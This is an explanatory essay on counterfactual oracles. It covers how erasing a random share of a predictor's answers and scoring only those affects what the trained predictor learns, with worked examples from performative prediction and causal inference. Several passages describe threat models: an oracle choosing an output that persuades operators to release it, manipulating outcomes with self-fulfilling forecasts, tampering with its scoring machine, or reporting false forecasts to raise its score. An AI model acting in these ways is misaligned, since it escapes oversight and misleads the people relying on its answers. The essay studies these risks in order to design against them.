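# Which hypothetical world a predictor learns from episodes in which its answers are erased

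## What is an erasure episode, and why train a predictor on one?

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions, leaving people to decide what to do with the answers. A counterfactual oracle predicts how some quantity would turn out if nobody read the prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed building one by hiding a small random share of the system's answers from everyone and rewarding the system only on those answers. They call the hiding of an answer an erasure.

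The proposal is almost a decade old, but researchers still pursue its aim. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor whose training never rewards it for the effects of its released predictions.

### Predictions that change their own outcome

An accident has partly blocked the main road from a concert, and as the crowd leaves, a navigation app estimates from current traffic that a small cross-country road is faster. So many drivers follow the advice that the small road jams and is no longer the fastest route. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) uses this example in its survey of performative prediction, the branch of machine learning that studies models whose predictions change the data they are meant to predict. The app's estimate was reasonable for a road to which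 it had sent no drivers. The jam is the reaction, meaning the change that people cause in an outcome by reading a prediction of it.

Reactions can also make a prediction come true. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give the example of a video platform whose model predicts that a visitor will like a video. The platform therefore displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to click. They trace the general worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any forecast with enough authority and reach would disturb the economy it described, so theory and statistics alone could never forecast the economy. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani partly answered him in 1954, as did Herbert Simon at about the same time. Suppose the outcome y depends on the published prediction ŷ through a function y = R(ŷ), and both lie between 0 and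 1. If R is continuous, its graph must meet the diagonal y = ŷ somewhere, and the prediction at that point comes true when published.

A graph can meet the diagonal more than once, though. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, imagine a highly trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. If it forecasts a rise, people buy and prices rise; if it forecasts a fall, people sell and prices fall, so either forecast would be accurate. A reward for accuracy favours whichever forecast leaves the market easier to predict, regardless of anything investors would care about. With a weak system this is a nuisance. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume the worst. They model the oracle as an arbitrarily intelligent agent that maximises its reward, and they assume that at least one possible output would get its operators to release the oracle and so bring the highest reward of all,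 which means the agent picks that output.

A forecast that leaves out people's reactions to it is also useful for a simpler reason. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that people who ask about future risks hope the predictions will turn out false because someone read the warning and acted on it. They need the oracle to predict what would happen if no one received the warning.

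### The counterfactual oracle, step by step

One question, together with its answer and its outcome, makes up an episode. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's design an episode runs like this:

1. The operators ask about F, a quantity that a machine can measure later. A company's stock price in three months' time would do.
2. The oracle outputs a number, o. Nobody has seen it yet.
3. A random draw decides whether an erasure, E, takes place. The probability is small.
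4. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read o. This is a read episode.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads o. An automated system stores it, waits for the real value of F to arrive from a source that the designers fixed beforehand, and pays the oracle a score S(F, o). This is an erased episode.

The reward is R = I_E · S(F, o), where I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise.

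The score S has to be a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the very distribution from which the outcome comes. Armstrong and O'Rourke need only the version for a single number, in which the expected score is highest when o equals the expectation of F. Minus the squared error has this property. Writing 𝔼 for expectation, and supposing for the moment that o cannot influence F,

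𝔼[−(F − o)²] = −Var(F) − (𝔼[F] − o)².

The variance does not depend on the oracle's output, and the last term is zero only when o = 𝔼[F]. If a profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8, an answer of 6 has an expected score of −4, while an answer of 8 has an expected score of −8.

Squared error belongs to a family of proper scoring rules that includes S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o) for any strictly convex, differentiable function g. This score is the height, at F, of the line tangent to g at o. Its expectation is the height of the same line at the mean of F. Since a strictly convex curve lies above its tangents everywhere except where they touch, the oracle maximizes its expected score by reporting the mean.

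Such an oracle reports only an average. In the example above, its answer of 6 is a profit that never occurs. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), a review of the subject, classifies squared error on the mean as proper but in general not strictly proper for whole distributions, because two forecasts with the same mean earn the same score. When people want probabilities, Armstrong and O'Rourke have the oracle give the most likely value and its probability, and they choose g so that both are correct.

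Now the factor I_E comes in. Read episodes contribute nothing, so the expected reward is

𝔼[R] = P(E) · 𝔼[S(F, o) | E].

P(E) is fixed, so the oracle's best answer depends only on how it scores in erased episodes. Nobody reads o in those episodes, so o cannot affect F, and 𝔼[F | E, o] = 𝔼[F | E] for every o. The assumption behind the squared-error formula therefore holds in exactly the episodes where the reward applies, and the best answer is o = 𝔼[F | E], the expectation of F given erasure. An output that would persuade the operators to release the oracle no longer has any advantage, because people see it only in episodes where the reward is zero regardless.

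This holds only if the automated scorer is tamper-proof and the oracle acts only to increase its reward in the current episode. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that operators must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure.

The design also limits what people can usefully ask. An answer to "will this medical treatment work?" is informative only if, whenever an erasure occurs, somebody tests the treatment and the scorer gets the result. *Contest* (Armstrong, 2019), a call for good questions with $1,000 in prize money, gives one way to work within this limit. Suppose funders want to know which of a million AI safety projects to support. They commit to picking two teams at random if they do not see the oracle's answer, funding both for a year and comparing the results. Then they ask which team would most consistently beat the others. The answer describes a year in which the funders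 chose at random, as they promised to do in an erasure. Armstrong concedes that such an answer might mean nothing real to its readers, since it concerns a world they do not live in.

### Twenty-six fictional companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke ran a small experiment to compare the two kinds of episode. They invented 26 companies and trained a neural network to predict each company's profit. The input is 26 numbers, all zero except for a one in the place of the company being asked about, and the network has a single hidden layer of 128 units. When an erasure hides the prediction, company number i earns 26 − i, so the first earns 25 and the last earns nothing. When investors and consumers read the prediction, they respond to it, and the company earns 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the predicted figure. The network learns only from erased episodes.

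Company 20, for example, earns 6 if nobody reads a prediction about it. The network predicts 6. In an episode where someone reads that prediction, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the prediction is off by 1.8.

Across all 26 companies, the mean squared error on erased episodes likewise falls to zero as the number of erased episodes grows, while the error on read episodes does not. A fully trained network answers 26 − i for company i, but readers raise the profit to 1.3 times that. The answer is therefore too low by 30% of the profit without readers, which is 7.5 for the first company and zero for the last. If the questions are spread evenly over the companies, these profit formulas imply that the mean squared error on read episodes levels off at about 19.

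Company 20 earns 6 when nobody reads a prediction and 7.8 when people read a prediction of 6. A published prediction of 7.8 would also have been wrong, because company 20 would have earned 4.2 + 4.68 = 8.88 once people read it. The only prediction that comes true after people read it is 10.5, since 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. Training the same network with the same scoring rule on read episodes would push its answer from 6 up through 7.8 and 8.88 towards 10.5.

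The experiment is weak evidence, and Armstrong and O'Rourke offer it as an illustration. There are only 26 possible inputs, and the profit for each is constant as long as nobody reads the prediction, so the network has little to do beyond memorising 26 numbers. Every company it receives as input also appears in its erased episodes. The network also gets no input about whether anyone will read its answer, so it could not have given one figure for readers and another for the scorer.

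### The same design as supervised learning

The argument for 𝔼[F | E] was about an agent that picks outputs to maximise reward. The network with 128 hidden units is only a function that an algorithm fits to examples, and two writers on AI alignment have described the whole design this way.

In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Paul Christiano starts from the usual workflow of supervised learning, which is to collect and label data, train a system on them, and deploy it. The data may go stale as the world changes, and they may contain accidental correlations that fail in use. Christiano proposes to keep training during deployment, on a random subset of the cases the system meets, chosen only after the system has given its answers. Any case may then turn out to be a training case. As long as the system cannot predict which cases will be chosen, there can be no noticeable difference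 between the training cases and the rest, so good behaviour on the training cases carries over to the others. He thinks this is more than most applications need, and would be surprised if researchers ever had to choose the cases with a cryptographic random number generator.

Wei Dai, in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, equated this procedure with Armstrong and O'Rourke's. On Dai's reading, an erasure means that the episode has been randomly selected for training. The score becomes the training loss, and the reward of zero on episodes where the answer is read becomes no update. The label is the true outcome, which the loss compares with the answer. People may look at the question while they produce the label, but the answer must stay hidden until the label exists.

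In this setting, Christiano's guarantee covers the questions, which come from the same pool in erased and read episodes, but not the outcomes, which differ by exactly the reaction. The companies could therefore produce an error of zero in one kind of episode and about 19 in the other, with identical questions and answers.

Dai at first held that the supervised version rules out cheating on the score, because a simple comparison of answer and label leaves nothing to exploit. In the comments under the post, Alex Turner objected that the loss is computed by a physical machine in the same world as the oracle, and that nothing makes this machine causally independent of the oracle's outputs. Dai later reported a change of mind. The exchange also led to a more general point about what a system learns to pursue. One trained system might try to shrink the true distance between its answer and the label,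 while another might try to shrink the number that the scoring machine records. The two behave identically in every training episode without tampering, so training scores can't be used to distinguish them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe an oracle that chooses its answer "as if it expected nobody to ever read it". This is the intended world, the hypothetical situation that the designers want the answers to describe. The network was not given this description. It was trained on questions and outcomes from episodes in which its answer stayed hidden, and an algorithm adjusted its weights until its outputs fitted the outcomes. Rubi and Johannes, writing about oracles that learn from historical records, observe that such records contain no case in which the oracle's prediction affected the outcome. This leaves open whether the oracle will go on to predict the real world or a world without its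 prediction. They note that training on erased episodes could give a different result, because the predictions in those episodes would have influenced the world if the unlikely erasure had not hidden them. But the answer changed nothing in an erased episode either, and many descriptions besides "nobody reads this" may fit a finite set of such episodes. The learned world is the hypothetical situation whose outcomes the trained answers in fact match. The question is which world that is, and whether it is the one the designers intended.

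## What does the training loss make the answers mean?

We can find out which world the network's answers describe by working out which answers minimize its training loss.

### An average over episodes that happened

Take squared error, and let q stand for everything that the network receives as input. Suppose n erased episodes share the input q, and their outcomes y have the average ȳ. If the network answers f(q), these episodes add

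Σ(f(q) − y)² = n(f(q) − ȳ)² + Σ(y − ȳ)²

to the loss. The last sum does not depend on the network. A network flexible enough to choose its answer to each input separately therefore does best by answering ȳ. As erased episodes accumulate, ȳ approaches 𝔼[Y | q, E], the expected outcome given this input and an erasure.

The logarithmic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what happened, and it yields a whole distribution. If a share p(y) of the erased episodes with input q ended in outcome y, a network that reports probabilities f(y) has the average loss

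−Σ p(y) log f(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log[p(y)/f(y)].

The final sum is never negative and is zero only when f equals p, so the best answer is P(Y = y | q, E). If a company earned 5 in six erased episodes and 9 in two, the best answer is 6 under squared error, and 75% for 5 and 25% for 9 under the logarithmic loss.

Current work on language models relies on the same argument. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains language models to forecast events, using questions whose answers are already on record and a reward equal to minus the squared error of the stated probability. It shows that, for a strictly proper score, maximising the expected reward amounts to minimising the expected discrepancy between the forecast and the true probability. This again assumes the flexibility condition, that some setting of the model reaches the maximum. Without flexibility, the model's answer is an average over more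 episodes than intended. For example, a network that could give only one answer for all 26 companies would answer 12.5.

Every y in the sums is a profit that some company really earned, and erasure only determines which episodes are included, so the objective contains no hypotheticals. Training on the same episodes without knowing why they were selected would have produced the same network. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe 𝔼[F | E] as the expected value in a counterfactual world where nobody saw the prediction. The loss alone doesn't justify that description, which also needs an argument about how the erased episodes came about.

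Readers can misinterpret a correct average. In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin discuss a model that predicted the risk of death for patients arriving with pneumonia. It predicted a lower risk for patients with a history of asthma because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. The low figure was correct as a frequency among past patients, but a doctor who took it as a reason to send an asthmatic patient home would have been badly misled.

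### Four ways to train on one company

Company 20 earns x = 6 when nobody reads a prediction about it, and 0.7x + 0.6o = 4.2 + 0.6o when people read the prediction o. If the network and the squared error are fixed and answers are erased in a share e of episodes, the designers can still decide which episodes count towards the loss, whether the network receives an erasure flag, and whether the training algorithm treats the outcome as a fixed number or as a function of the answer.

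When the predictor trains only on erased episodes, the loss is (o − 6)², so the answer is 6. The share e affects only how long training takes. How the algorithm treats the outcome doesn't change the answer either, because the answer doesn't affect the outcome in these episodes.

If the network trains on all episodes and its input includes an erasure flag, the same question with the flag on and off makes two different inputs, so the network can minimise the loss on each separately. With the flag on, it answers 6. With the flag off, its answer o has to equal the profit that results from that answer, so o = 4.2 + 0.6o, which gives 10.5.

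**All episodes, no flag, outcomes taken as given.** This is ordinary supervised learning on everything that happens. The network has one answer for both kinds of episode, and the best one is the average outcome. The average itself depends on the answer that people have been reading:

o = e·x + (1 − e)(0.7x + 0.6o).

Collecting the terms in o gives

o = x(0.7 + 0.3e)/(0.4 + 0.6e),

which is 9.52 at e = 0.1 and 7.29 at e = 0.5. Training gets there in rounds. At e = 0.1, a network that starts by answering 6 produces an average outcome of 7.62. After retraining it answers 7.62, which produces 8.49, and each further round closes 46% of the remaining gap to 9.52.

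Hardt (2026) proves the general result in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. If the average outcome is αf* + βh, where h is the prediction in use and f* does not depend on h, repeated retraining settles at αf*/(1 − β), provided −1 < β < 1. Here f* is 6, α is 0.7 + 0.3e and β is 0.6(1 − e), which gives the formula above. Hardt also considers a penalty of δo² on large answers, which keeps retraining stable when the reaction is strong. With this penalty, the company's answer at e = 0.1 becomes 4.38/(0.46 + δ). At δ = 0.27 this happens to equal 6, although the training does not distinguish erased episodes from read ones.

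**All episodes, no flag, gradient through the reaction.** Now the algorithm looks for the answer with the lowest loss once the effect of the answer on the profit has been counted. The loss is

e(o − x)² + (1 − e)(0.4o − 0.7x)²,

because the error in a read episode is o − 0.7x − 0.6o. Setting the derivative to zero gives

o = x(0.28 + 0.72e)/(0.16 + 0.84e),

or 8.66 at e = 0.1. To see why this is lower than 9.52, start at 9.52 and lower the answer by 1. The answer moves closer to the 6 of the erased episodes by the full amount. In read episodes the profit falls by 0.6 along with the answer, so the gap there widens by only 0.4. An algorithm that takes outcomes as given ignores that fall in profit, and so it counts the widening as 1.

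| Training | Answer at e = 0.1 | Answer at e = 0.5 | Profit once people read it (e = 0.1) | Mean squared error over all episodes (e = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased episodes only | 6 | 6 | 7.8 | 2.92 |
| All episodes, with a truthful flag | 6 (on), 10.5 (off) | 6 (on), 10.5 (off) | 10.5 | 0 |
| All episodes, no flag, outcomes taken as given | 9.52 | 7.29 | 9.91 | 1.38 |
| All episodes, no flag, gradient through the reaction | 8.66 | 6.62 | 9.39 | 1.20 |

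The answers 6 and 10.5 are profits that company 20 earns, each in a situation that a person can describe. It never earns 9.52, because it earns 9.91 when people read that answer and 6 when an erasure hides it. The best description of 9.52 is the profit to expect before the random draw that erases one answer in ten. If the designers erased one in two instead, for reasons of cost, the answer would drop by more than 2 with no change in the company or its investors. The answer 8.66 is not even an average of profits that the company earns, because when the predictor gives that answer, the average profit over both kinds of episode is 9.05.

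A mixture also doesn't have to lie between the two describable answers. Suppose people reacted twice as strongly, so that the company earned 4.2 + 1.2o. The only prediction that would come true after people read it would then be −21. If the answer were erased in one episode in five, retraining on the mixture would settle at 114.

### The update rule

Two of the four networks in the table train on the same mix of episode types with the same loss, but end up at 9.52 and 8.66. The literature on performative prediction has names for both results. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), who introduced the framework in an earlier paper also called *Performative Prediction*, call a predictor performatively stable if no other predictor has a lower loss on the outcomes its own use produces, and performatively optimal if no other predictor would have a lower loss once in use.

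For company 20, the stable and optimal forecasts are both 10.5 when people read every answer, because the loss there is zero and cannot be lower. This depends on profits involving no chance. The same paper also considers a coin whose bias responds to the forecast. With illustrative values put into its formulas, a coin that would come up heads 60% of the time without any reaction has a stable forecast of 62.5%, which is also how often it comes up heads once people read that forecast. The optimal forecast is 66.7%, although the coin then comes up heads only 63.3% of the time. Exaggerating lowers the expected loss because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under mild conditions on how outcomes respond to predictions, the score-maximising report almost never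 equals the probability that results from it. In its simulations, errors above 5 to 10% were common.

Details that a designer may not think of as choices determine which of the two a system approaches. Treutlein and Hudson show in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that ordinary stochastic gradient training, which scores an answer against an outcome and differentiates only with respect to the answer, pushes towards accurate forecasts. Policy gradients are reinforcement-learning methods that try varied answers and reinforce the ones that scored well. They push towards the optimum, because an answer that made its own outcome easier to predict also scored well. Learning a lookup table of the score each answer earns has the same effect. Treutlein and Hudson add that a search over training methods can bring back the push towards the optimum unnoticed. For example, a developer who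 chose between the two unflagged networks in the table by their error would pick the one at 1.20.

Policy-gradient methods can differ in the answers they train toward, however, depending on whether the answers they compare share an outcome. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains language-model agents on real events that have not yet happened, with minus the squared error as the reward. It uses GRPO, a policy-gradient method that samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In *FutureWorld* the whole group is scored against the same outcome. If people had read one of the answers and reacted, the shift in the outcome would have changed every answer's score, and most of the credit for causing the shift would have cancelled in the comparison. By this arithmetic, training this way on company 20 would end near 9.52, whereas a policy gradient that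 compared answers across separate episodes, each with its own outcome, would end near 8.66.

Episodes in which people read the answer bring two further complications. First, several answers can be accurate, as with the stock-market oracle. In a bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all come true once people read them. Under their formula, retraining leads to 10% from any starting forecast below 60%, and to 90% from any starting forecast above it, so the initial weights determine what the flag-off answer describes.

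The other is that there may be no accurate answer. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) simulates an alarm that predicts a bad outcome, with staff who step in and prevent the outcome whenever the predicted risk exceeds 50%. If a case has a 60% risk without intervention, the first model, trained before anybody used the alarm, predicts 60%, so staff prevent the outcome. The next model, trained on those results, predicts almost no risk, so staff leave the case alone. No prediction would be accurate, because any prediction of 50% or less leads to a risk of 60%, and any higher prediction leads to a risk of zero. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can still be accurate in a weaker sense if it may draw its forecasts at random and only has to match the outcomes on a chosen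 set of statistical checks, but it also finds that such forecasts are often undesirable.

Training only on erased episodes avoids all of this. In the alarm example, it gives 60% regardless of the starting weights or which of the two update rules the designers use.

### A symbol for erasure

The flagged network closely resembles a design in the literature on oracles. Christiano asked whether the counterfactual oracle needed a reward function or whether a plain sequence predictor would do. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, replied that a sequence predictor was enough. It receives a history h of past observations and its own past predictions, and outputs a prediction p of the next observation y. Whenever an erasure hides a prediction, a special symbol enters the history just before that prediction. The oracle must always give the best prediction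 of y for the history with the symbol added, even when people will read the answer. This is the flagged network with the flag permanently on, and it gives 6 for company 20.

Armstrong requires that, once the symbol is present, the prediction makes no difference to what comes next. Writing E for the symbol,

P(y | h, E, p) = P(y | h, E, p′)

for every observation y, every history h and every pair of predictions p and p′. A leak would break the condition. If one erased answer in ten reached investors after all, the erased episodes would themselves be a mixture, and the formula for unflagged training with e = 0.9 gives an answer of 6.19. Careless record-keeping would have the same effect. Operators who add the symbol to obtain an answer, read that answer, and later train on the outcome with the symbol still in place are filing a read episode among the erased ones.

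Armstrong finds the answer with the symbol easier to interpret than the answer without it. Without the symbol, the predictor searches for a prediction that confirms itself, and people who do not already understand the situation well have no idea where such a prediction will lie. The difference between the two answers can also serve as a rough measure of manipulation. Armstrong adds a variant that uses no symbol, in which an oracle with a causal model of the world would compute the best prediction assuming that an erasure happens. This requires an oracle that can represent an erasure, whereas a network that has only minimised a loss on marked episodes has learned which outcomes go with the mark.

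Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) generalize this condition in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. They show that if a variable A blocks every causal route from the forecast to Y, a forecast of Y given A cannot change its own target. If one knows only which variables can influence which, this blocking is also necessary to guarantee that a correct forecast exists. In their example, a government facing an epidemic imposes distancing exactly when the forecast is bad. A single forecast of case numbers is then always wrong, but a pair of forecasts, one with distancing and one without, can be right. Armstrong's symbol blocks the route from forecast to outcome only when the symbol is present.

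The same paper warns that a proper score can reward a false forecast even when the forecast cannot affect the target. Suppose an official picks whichever of two programmes has the higher forecast chance of success, and the true chances are 50% and 25%. If the forecaster is honest, the official picks the first programme and the forecaster's expected score is −0.25. If the forecaster gives the first programme only 20%, the official picks the second, and the expected score rises to −0.19 because the second programme's result is easier to predict. The official never runs the first programme, so no outcome exposes the false figure. An oracle could exploit an erasure scheme in the same way if its answers affected which episodes counted. Choosing those episodes at random, independently of the answers, prevents this.

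### Learning the reaction from past predictions

A designer might hope to train on episodes in which people read the prediction, then remove the effect of their reaction. This requires estimating how the outcome depends on the prediction. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) examines when ordinary supervised learning can provide that estimate. The learner predicts the outcome Y from a case's features x and the prediction ŷ that people saw. The target is 𝔼[Y | x, do(ŷ)], where do(ŷ) means that someone sets the prediction to ŷ from outside.

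In general, the learner cannot find this function. If the earlier predictor was deterministic, each x occurs with only one ŷ. The record for company 20 always pairs a prediction of 6 with a profit of 7.8. A profit of 4.2 + 0.6ŷ fits that record, but so do 1.3ŷ and a constant profit of 7.8 that ignores the prediction. Records for more companies do not help. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment, the trained network's prediction always equals the profit without readers, so a rule based on either number fits every read episode equally well.

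Mendler-Dünner and colleagues find three circumstances that break the tie:

- The published predictions contain random noise. If company 20's prediction is sometimes 5 and sometimes 7, its profit is 7.2 or 8.4, and the slope of 0.6 is plain.
- The old predictor was a more complicated function of x than the direct effect of x on the outcome, and the two effects simply add up. Any part of the outcome that follows the predictor's extra twists must then come from the prediction.
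- The predictions take only a few distinct values, while the direct effect of x is smooth. A jump in outcomes where the prediction switches from one value to the next reveals its effect. This too assumes that the two effects add up.

The method was tested on census data about incomes, with simulated reactions added. When the predictions came from a deterministic linear predictor, a learner trained on 200,000 cases attributed the whole outcome to the prediction, and it did worse on a new predictor's outcomes than a learner without access to predictions. When the predictions were noisy, more complex or rounded, it did about as well as a learner trained directly on the new predictor's outcomes, and a small amount of noise was enough. With only 5,000 cases, however, the errors grew as the new predictions moved further from the old ones. The method also assumes that a prediction about one person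 doesn't affect other people's outcomes (no interference).

Two successors from 2026 change what the analyst needs. Hardt recovers the strength of the reaction from two rounds of retraining, with no added noise. In the unflagged example, the answers went from 6 to 7.62 to 8.49, so the second step was 0.54 times the first. That ratio is the strength of the reaction, 0.6, multiplied by the share of episodes in which people read the answer, 90%. The calculation fails if the reaction changes between rounds.

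Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, take on the easier task of detecting whether any reaction exists. Before a model is deployed, they randomly assign yes-or-no predictions to cases and compare how often the event happens in the two groups. By their formula, telling a rate of 50% from one of 60% takes at least about 190 cases per group, and telling 50% from 51% takes at least about 19,200. With these minimum numbers, the test would succeed only about half the time. The formula also relies on the assumption that predictions affect all cases alike, and reactions in opposite directions could cancel out. The test also requires giving cases random predictions, which a lender setting interest rates or a hospital choosing treatments may have no right to do.

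Even a perfect estimate of this kind would leave out the number the counterfactual oracle is meant to give. From randomised predictions about company 20, we can learn that it earns 4.2 + 0.6ŷ when people read ŷ. Setting ŷ to zero gives 4.2, which is the profit when investors have read a forecast of zero profit. When they have no forecast to read, the company earns 6, and that figure appears only in episodes where nobody saw a prediction.

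## When is that average the same as a counterfactual?

Suppose company 20 earned 7.8 after people read a prediction of 6, and someone asks what it would have earned if an erasure had hidden the prediction. The answer is a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened under a condition that did not hold. The trained network can only give an average over other episodes, in which the prediction was hidden. Whether that average answers the question depends on what "would have" means and on how the erased episodes came about.

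### Three accounts of "would have"

Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, compares possible worlds, which are complete ways that history could have gone. On his account, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when some world with both A and C is more similar to the actual world than any world with A but without C. The philosopher Kit Fine had objected that this gives the wrong result for Richard Nixon and the nuclear button. Most people accept that if Nixon had pressed it, a nuclear war would have followed. But a world in which he presses it and the signal dies in the wire is far more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis replied with a ranking of what counts towards similarity, from most to least important:

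1. avoiding large, widespread violations of the laws of nature;
2. extending the region of space and time in which the two worlds match perfectly;
3. avoiding even small, local violations of the laws;
4. approximate similarity, which counts for little or nothing.

The nearest world in which Nixon presses the button therefore matches ours exactly until just before he presses it. Then a few extra neurons fire in his brain. Lewis calls this a small miracle because it breaks the laws of the actual world. After that, events follow those laws, and the war begins. Stopping the signal would take another miracle and would still leave fingerprints on the button, so the resulting world would match ours only approximately.

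For company 20, the nearest world with an erasure matches actual history until the random draw, which comes out the other way. Nobody reads the prediction, and the company earns 6. If a further miracle among investors raised the profit to 7.8 despite the erasure, that world would look more like ours, but this resemblance counts for almost nothing in judging which world is nearest.

In *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence*, Elga argues from the physics of irreversible processes that Lewis's analysis often fails to give the result Lewis wanted, that later events depend on earlier ones and not the reverse. If Elga is right, the ranking might not hold the past fixed for an erasure either. Lewis also considered a cruder rule, which stipulates that the hypothetical world matches the actual one until shortly before the supposed event. He thought it too narrow because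 it only works for suppositions about a particular time, not for ones like "if kangaroos had no tails". The erasure of one answer happens at a particular time, so the cruder rule is enough here.

Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, replaces similarity with a causal model. The model has background variables, which it leaves unexplained, and one equation for each remaining variable, giving its value in terms of its causes. Write E = 1 when an erasure happens and E = 0 when people read the answer, so that the average from training is 𝔼[Y | q, E = 1]. If D is the result of the random draw, x the profit without readers and o the prediction, company 20 follows two equations:

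E := D

Y := x if E = 1, and 0.7x + 0.6o if E = 0.

Pearl models the supposition of an erasure by replacing the first equation with E := 1 and solving the resulting system. This is the intervention do(E = 1), and it gives a profit of x, which is 6. In Nixon's case, the intervention changes whether he presses the button but not the wiring, so the war follows.

Lewis and Pearl both keep the past as it was, but people sometimes revise it. In an example that Lewis borrows, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel, so if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis calls revising the past in this way back-tracking. He grants that it is correct in some conversations, then sets it aside.

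*Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) gave a general formal version much later. It keeps every equation and lets the background variables change, preferably by little. In its example, Y is X plus a background term, and Z is X + Y plus another background term. Observing X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2 fixes the two terms at 1 and −1, and the question is what Z would have been if Y had been 3. Pearl's surgery leaves X at 1 and gives Z = 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. Backtracking traces the extra unit of Y to an earlier source. Z is again 3 if that source is Y's own background term, 4 if it is X, and 3.5 if the two contribute equally. The analyst chooses between these answers by supplying a distribution P_B(u\* | u), the probability of each alternative background u\* when the actual background was u.

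The line between Lewis and the backtrackers is not sharp, because a ranking of worlds can itself backtrack. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) gives an example in which two people throw rocks at a bottle and the first rock to arrive shatters it. Suppose the nearest world in which the slower person doesn't throw is one in which neither of them throws. Then the bottle would have survived if the slower person hadn't thrown, even though the other person's rock broke it. Psychologists cited by von Kügelgen and colleagues found that most people do not backtrack when asked directly about the effects of a supposition. An oracle's users are asking that kind of question when they ask what an erasure would do to a profit, so the interventional reading is the natural one for them.

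### Conditions for the equality

An average over cases where something happened can differ from the result of making it happen. In the example with X, Y and Z, the three background terms have mean zero and variance one. Z averages 4.5 in cases where Y happens to be 3, because a high Y tends to come with a high X, but it averages 3 if someone sets Y to 3.

Statisticians have worked out when the two agree. Let Y(erased) be the outcome an episode would have if an erasure hid its answer, and Y(read) the outcome if people read it. Every episode has both of these potential outcomes, but only one of them ever occurs. The average from training equals the interventional answer under three conditions:

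1. In every erased episode, the recorded outcome Y is Y(erased), whatever happens to the answers in other episodes.
2. Among episodes with the same input q, whether an erasure happens is independent of Y(erased).
3. Every input q has some chance of an erasure.

The input must also be settled before the draw, so that an erasure cannot change it. The proof is then short:

𝔼[Y | q, E = 1] = 𝔼[Y(erased) | q, E = 1]  (condition 1)

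= 𝔼[Y(erased) | q]  (condition 2)

= 𝔼[Y | q, do(E = 1)].

The last step holds because, under do(E = 1), every episode with input q has the outcome Y(erased). Condition 3 ensures that the average on the left exists. If it fails, the network has no erased episodes with that input, so its answer is an extrapolation.

Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, a comparison of the main frameworks for causal reasoning, split condition 1 into two parts. Episodes must not interfere with each other, and the treatment must come in only one version. The second part is easy to overlook with an oracle. If the operators announce some erasures but not others, investors may respond to the announcement, and "the profit if an erasure hides the answer" is no longer one quantity. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), by Miguel Hernán and James Robins, calls the one-version requirement consistency,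 condition 2 exchangeability and condition 3 positivity.

Condition 2 requires erasure to be independent of Y(erased), which has a definite value even in episodes where people read the answer. Erasure is not independent of the company's actual profit, since the reaction changes that profit, but the condition doesn't require it to be. Training on erased episodes also doesn't require independence from Y(read), though an experimenter who wanted to measure the reaction would need independence from both potential outcomes.

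Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, derives the same equality from equations. If Y depends only on a treatment and on background factors that are independent of the treatment, then those factors have the same distribution whether we condition on the treatment or set it, so the two averages are equal. Pearl also warns that more data reduce the effect of a poor initial guess about a statistical quantity, but do not make the answer less sensitive to a causal assumption. If something that raises profits also makes erasure more likely, and the network has no input that reveals it, training on more erased episodes will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

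### What the random draw does

If a committee decided which answers to hide, the equation for E would contain everything that influenced the committee, such as the state of the market, which also affects profits. Pearl's surgery deletes those influences in a model, and the analyst then has to know the remaining equations to calculate what follows. If a random device controls the erasures instead, those influences are physically removed, and the equation for E really is E := D. Since nothing that affects the company's profit also affects D, the erased episodes are a fair sample of what do(E = 1) would produce in all episodes with the same inputs. The analyst doesn't need to model how investors behave, because the outcomes come from actual investors. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, by contrast, the oracle's answers are erased only in a model that the system plans with.

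The draw also makes the three accounts agree. On Lewis's account, the miracle only has to reverse the draw, which takes one changed bit in the device, and history up to that point can match perfectly. A backtracker who changes the background as little as possible has to change only D, so the past differs only at the device. If a committee instead hid answers only in calm markets, the same backtracker would conclude that the market would have had to be calm, and might arrive at a different profit.

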